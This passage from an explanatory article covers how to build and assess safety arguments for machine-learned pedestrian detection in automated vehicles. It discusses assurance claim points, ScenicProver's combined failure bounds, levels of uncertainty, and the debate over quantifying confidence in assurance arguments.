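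The arrow with the subscript "ind" marks an inductive step, so the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty even if the vehicle meets every VT and DC. Burton says engineers should make this "leap of faith" as small as possible. The budget formula supplies the arithmetic that Burton's version doesn't specify, but it can't show that the samples resemble what the car will encounter on the road or that the list of error classes is complete. It also can't show that a measured property, such as resistance to small pixel changes, has much to do with missed pedestrians, a connection Burton asks developers to demonstrate.

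In 2019, Burton and colleagues marked the places where a safety case needs this kind of support, which they call assurance claim points (ACPs). At each ACP, engineers add a separate argument for believing that step. The examples in the last column are for the hypothetical vehicle.

| Point | What engineers have to justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACP1 | The assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle are valid | The monitor lets through at most 2% of night and heavy rain |
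| ACP2 | The performance required of the function is enough for the vehicle to be safe | The vehicle has no more than 2 encounters per hour |
| ACP3 | The training process, type of model and settings are suitable | The network's input resolution is high enough for small children |
| ACP4 | The training data are sufficient | The images include people in unusual clothes |
| ACP5 | The test data are sufficient | The test routes resemble those in service |
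| ACP6 | The results on the test data support the claim | Thirty misses are enough to judge the radar |

ACP1 and ACP2 belong to the argument for the whole vehicle, and the other four concern the learned function. For ACP5, engineers have to show that the test data can reveal dangerous faults and also represent the input domain. A representative sample contains few difficult encounters. If engineers add more, they have to weight the results by situation.

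ACP6 requires evidence that the measured value correlates with actual performance, and that it still applies when a failure has a cause nobody knew about. Burton and colleagues found ordinary test sets weak on several of these points, partly because they are likely to share the training data's biases.

### Joining proofs, tests and assumptions

*ScenicProver* automates part of this work. In its braking example, a car must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each measure the distance, and the software takes the median of the three readings. The researchers assumed that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, even if the camera is wrong. The researchers proved this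 step, which covers 35% of the simulated scenes, and ran eight hours of simulation for the other 65%.

The tool calculated that perception stays accurate in at least 95.59% of scenes, with 99.9% confidence. The researchers assumed that the brakes respond as specified in at least 99% of scenes, also with 99.9% confidence. The car needs both, and the chance that either fails is at most 4.41% + 1% = 5.41%, so both work in at least 94.59% of scenes. The confidence in this combined figure is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. Multiplying the confidences requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, but the correction described earlier gives the same figure without assuming independence.

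Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave only 91.55%, but the gain from adding them may be partly an artefact. If the guarantees hold in the simulation, the rate of perception failures over all scenes should be about the same in both runs, but it was 6.1% without the guarantees and 3.6% with them. The simulated sensors may have violated the guarantees on which the proof relies, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

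A second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, is easier to interpret. No run failed. The bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81% at 99.9% confidence because 53% of the scenes needed no simulation. The researchers spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand, whereas the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in minutes. A proof checker verified both sets of proofs.

The bounds apply only to the simulated systems, and a failure bound of 5.41% is far too high for a real car. The rule for adding failure bounds is still useful when several parts must all work, such as the invented vehicle's perception and brakes.

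Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on the Validation and Verification of Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a broader combination. Fränzle, in *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, describes it as combining the vehicle's architecture and physical-world constraints on how things move and what kinds of things exist with statistical guarantees about how a network generalises from individual data points. Engineers can then pose vehicle safety as a verification problem, with traditional safety mechanisms bridging the gap between perception performance and vehicle safety.

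The argument for the invented vehicle could combine a limit on misses per image, the tracker's rule of three detections in a row, and the fact that someone walking moves about 15 cm between images. The statistical guarantee is the weak part because such guarantees generally require independent samples from the same distribution as the inputs on the road, and Burton and Herd point out that developers often can't meet these conditions.

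### Doubts without a probability

Some doubts don't fit into the budget formula. Burton and Herd sort uncertainty using a scale by the economist Sheila Dow. The examples are for the invented vehicle.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether someone steps out in the next minute |
| 2 | The size of a probability | Whether the radar misses 10% or 24% |
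| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether dummies are as hard to detect as people |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands how the situation works | Whether there are dangerous scenes that nobody has thought of |

Statistics can handle levels 1 and 2. A thousand more runs with the same dummies would narrow the interval at level 2 but would not reduce the doubt at level 3. At level 4, engineers can't get reliable numbers and have to rely mostly on qualitative judgement.

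Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty by severity. It is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, severe if there is only enough for a partial judgement, and ignorance if there is too little for any judgement. They would place high confidence in an argument only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels.

They apply this to a pedestrian detector and find a serious problem at the start of the argument. Nobody can fully define a pedestrian, so developers can describe the input space only in words, which can leave severe uncertainty or even ignorance at level 4. They suggest detecting every obstacle, human or not, as one remedy. This would suit the invented vehicle, because it has to stop for anything solid in its path, although it would still need to recognise people who are about to step out. They also suggest narrower assumptions about the surroundings and continued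 observation in service. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs have a similar problem. Such inputs are rare and hard to define, so tests of the monitor remain uncertain at levels 3 and 4.

Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible even in uncertain surroundings if engineers understand the system well, or even for an opaque network if the task is simple and well defined. They consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023 if the surroundings, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. A camera network in unrestricted city traffic is close to this last case. Restricting the invented vehicle to low speed and dry daylight simplifies its surroundings, which may also reduce doubts that the budget formula leaves out.

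### Whether one overall number is meaningful

The figure of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ is an estimate of how often the vehicle fails. Some researchers also want a number for how much confidence to place in the whole safety argument, but that number is more controversial.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate confidence in an argument with subjective logic, the calculus used in CUBICS. Every claim and piece of evidence gets a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, and every step gets a judgement of how well its conclusion follows. In a small example with three pieces of evidence, they gave each step a belief of 0.95. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, the belief in the top claim was only 0.86. Weaker evidence lowered it to 0.74, with a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Engineers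 can use this calculation to find weak points in the argument and see how much new evidence would help.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns general-purpose AI models, similarly argues that developers can use a probability to see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually presented an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. The same objection applies to the 2026 paper by Herd and colleagues, who illustrate their method on a simple example. They acknowledge that several of their operators require independent evidence, which engineers often lack, for instance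 when several metrics come from the same data set. They also report that few practitioners use such methods, mainly because of the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

Others use numbers for a more limited purpose. In the method from the slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, the doubt about the top claim is normally the sum of the doubts about all the evidence, so 20 items with a doubt of 1% each give 20%. Assessors use the figure to find weak parts and compare arguments, but not to make the overall decision. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites Bloomfield and Rushby, who hold that no single measurement can capture confidence and look separately at the positive case, at objections that could defeat it, and at the doubts that remain. According to the CUBICS paper by Herd and colleagues, complete statistical evidence for a whole system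 is typically neither available nor required in industry, and safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning.

A small calculation for the invented vehicle supports this more limited use. If the radar tests were so misleading that the radar catches none of the people the detector misses, the failure probability would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The average over both possibilities meets the vehicle's target only if the chance that the tests were this misleading is below 3.8%. Nobody can measure whether that chance is 2% or 6%, so the release decision shouldn't depend on an overall figure that includes it. The estimated failure rate is still worth calculating, because engineers can compare it with the target and later check it against data from vehicles in service.

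### Questions for an assessor

Under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself rests on factual, objective data, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises it. An assessor of a vehicle like the invented one could test this with the following questions:

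- How did the engineers count encounters, and does the number per hour still hold after the restriction?
- Which pedestrians does the detector's contract leave out, and what protects them?
- How often does the detector fail in the encounters that the monitor wrongly lets through?
- Did testers measure the radar's coverage on people whom the current version of the detector missed?
- How did they look for people whom every sensor missed, and for people whom the labels omit?
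- Which factors in the calculation are upper bounds, and what is their joint confidence level?
- Which single change to an assumption would put the vehicle over its target, and what evidence rules that change out?
- Which pieces of evidence share a data set, a simulator or a labelling team?
- What result would have led the manufacturer to refuse release, and did anyone write it down before the tests?
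- Which events in service would invalidate the argument, and who has the authority to stop the fleet?
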